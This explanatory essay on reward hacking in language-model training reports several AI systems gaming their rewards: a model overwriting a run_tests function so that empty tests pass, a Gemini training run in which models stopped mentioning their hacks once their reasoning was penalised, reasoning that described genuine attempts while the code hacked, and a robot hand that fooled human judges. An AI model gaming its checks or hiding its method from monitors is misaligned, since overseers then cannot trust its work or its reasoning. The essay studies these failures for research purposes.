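Theory doesn't favour either side. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward lowers the expected true reward. They proved that this condition almost never holds if the learner can choose actions at random, because the two rewards would have to rank all policies the same way, or one of them would have to rate all policies equally.

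For example, suppose three options have true values of 0, 1 and 1.5, and the proxy gives them 0, 1 and 2. The proxy ranks them correctly. But if a learner switches from the middle option to a gamble with a 52 percent chance of the best option and a 48 percent chance of the worst, its expected proxy reward rises from 1 to 1.04 while its expected true value falls from 1 to 0.78. This is a strict standard, since the best option is the same under both rewards. It applies equally to a bare success signal with a small error and to a list of 20 terms.

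### Partial credit for passing tests

Partial credit might reduce hacking, because it rewards honest attempts that fall short. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared it with an all-or-nothing reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 programming problems and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

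The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests would evaluate the answer. If the model included its own run_tests, that version replaced the real one, and the model could pass by writing tests that checked nothing.

Both rewards gave 0.5 for code that compiled. The rest depended on the tests:

All-or-nothing: 3 if the answer passes every test, otherwise 0

Partial credit: 3 × (tests passed / total tests)

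An honest answer that passed six of ten tests therefore earned 0.5 under the first reward and 2.3 under the second. A successful hack earned 3.5 under both.

With partial credit, the model found its first hack no later but took slightly longer to start hacking regularly, though the delay was not statistically significant. By the end of training, hacking had reached about the same level under both rewards, and the model solved only slightly more problems with partial credit.

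Wong and colleagues attribute this to the smaller advantage that training gave the first 50 hacks under partial credit. As with DeepSeek's R1, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training compared each answer with the group. If one answer is a hack and the other 15 are wrong, the hack has an advantage of about +3.9 under the all-or-nothing reward. If five of the wrong answers pass no tests, five pass half and five pass 90 percent, partial credit reduces the hack's advantage to about +1.3. That is still the highest in the group, so training still makes hacking more likely, but more slowly.

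In two runs with partial credit, one of them without the loophole, the model's answers also grew suddenly until they hit the length limit and stopped making sense. Wong and colleagues saw no such breakdown with the all-or-nothing reward alone.

The comparison covers one small model and one loophole. It also tests only one kind of structure, partial credit, which describes the result in more detail but does not specify the method. A deduction for writing a function called run_tests would have targeted the hack directly, but a designer who knew enough to add that deduction could have closed the loophole instead.

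### Penalising what a model writes about its method

A penalty on the method can also end up applying to something else. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by writing something different about its method.

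Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61 percent over the course of training. But solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

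Byrnes predicts this pattern for rewards that depend on catching bad behaviour. The model could lose reward for a shortcut only if it mentioned the shortcut.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacking less. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking. The penalised run was small and did not contribute to any production model, and at the end of it the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks.

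A simpler version of the problem had appeared in 2017, when OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand on human judgements of whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to block the camera's view of the object, which made it look to the human judges as if it had taken hold. In both cases, the reward depended on evidence of the behaviour, and the evidence was easier to change than the behaviour.

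Developers use a model's written reasoning to find faults in other parts of the reward, so losing that evidence matters. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes written reasoning as a boon for safety researchers, who can read how a model reached its answer. Google gives the accidental penalty as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

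Rewarding an explanation can still make sense when people want the explanation for its own sake, as with DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in a single language. It becomes a problem when the designer wants to learn about something else from the explanation. MONA avoids part of this problem because its overseer judges the action itself.

Even a reward with no term about shortcuts can distort a model's reasoning. Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original model. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment*, models trained with this penalty learned to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. One plausible explanation is that the penalty kept the reasoning close to what the original model would have written, while the reward for passing tests changed only the code.

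### A faulty reward and a wrongly learned goal

In all the cases of reward hacking above, the reward gave a high score to something the designer did not want. A learner can also behave in unintended ways when the reward does not have this fault.

Suppose a designer wants a learner to reach a flag in a corridor and gives it a reward of 1 for doing so. The learner starts in the middle, and throughout training the flag is at the right-hand end. The learner could learn either "go to the flag" or "go right", since both earn the reward during training. If the designer then moves the flag to the left-hand end, a learner that has learned "go right" walks away from it and earns nothing. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco and colleagues documented it in 2022 in the video game CoinRun, where a program trained with the coin always at the end of the level often ran past the coin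 when they put it somewhere else.

A designer can tell which problem has occurred by checking how much reward the unwanted behaviour earns. The boat earned a high score while it circled, so its reward was at fault. The learner that walks away from the flag earns nothing, so the reward is correct, but the learner has learned the wrong thing from it.

Added structure can address a faulty reward, because a new term can lower the score of the unwanted behaviour or raise the score of the intended one. But it cannot fix a wrongly learned goal if the training situations stay the same. If the flag is always on the right, "go right" and "go to the flag" lead to the same actions in every state the learner visits, so any reward calculated from states and actions gives both policies the same return, however many terms it has. A bonus for moving right would make the problem worse by rewarding that movement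 for its own sake.

The remedy here is to change the training situations. If the flag is on the left in one episode in ten, a learner that always goes right fails a tenth of the time. The plain reward for reaching the flag then favours the intended policy without any extra terms. But the designer has to realise that the position of the flag might matter, just as a designer who writes a penalty has to foresee what to penalise.

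A reward that also depended on the learner's internal activity, as Byrnes suggests, could in principle distinguish two learners that act alike. A reward for written reasoning could too, if one learner wrote about the flag and the other about the right-hand end. But the Google run shows the risk that training will change what the learner writes without changing its goal.

A language model might learn to aim for a high grade instead of aiming to do the task. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, calls such models *reward seekers*. This wrong goal is especially hard to detect because, as long as the grader approves only of good work, a reward seeker behaves the same as a model that aims to do the task. Extra reward terms would not separate the two, because the reward seeker would try to satisfy those terms too.

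Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for the difference. They took copies of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and trained them on invented documents about what the grader likes and what some other authority, such as users or the law, likes. They then tracked whom the model preferred to please as reinforcement learning went on. vigji tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not appear. Training on checkable answers therefore does not always turn a model into a reward seeker, at least as far as this test can detect.
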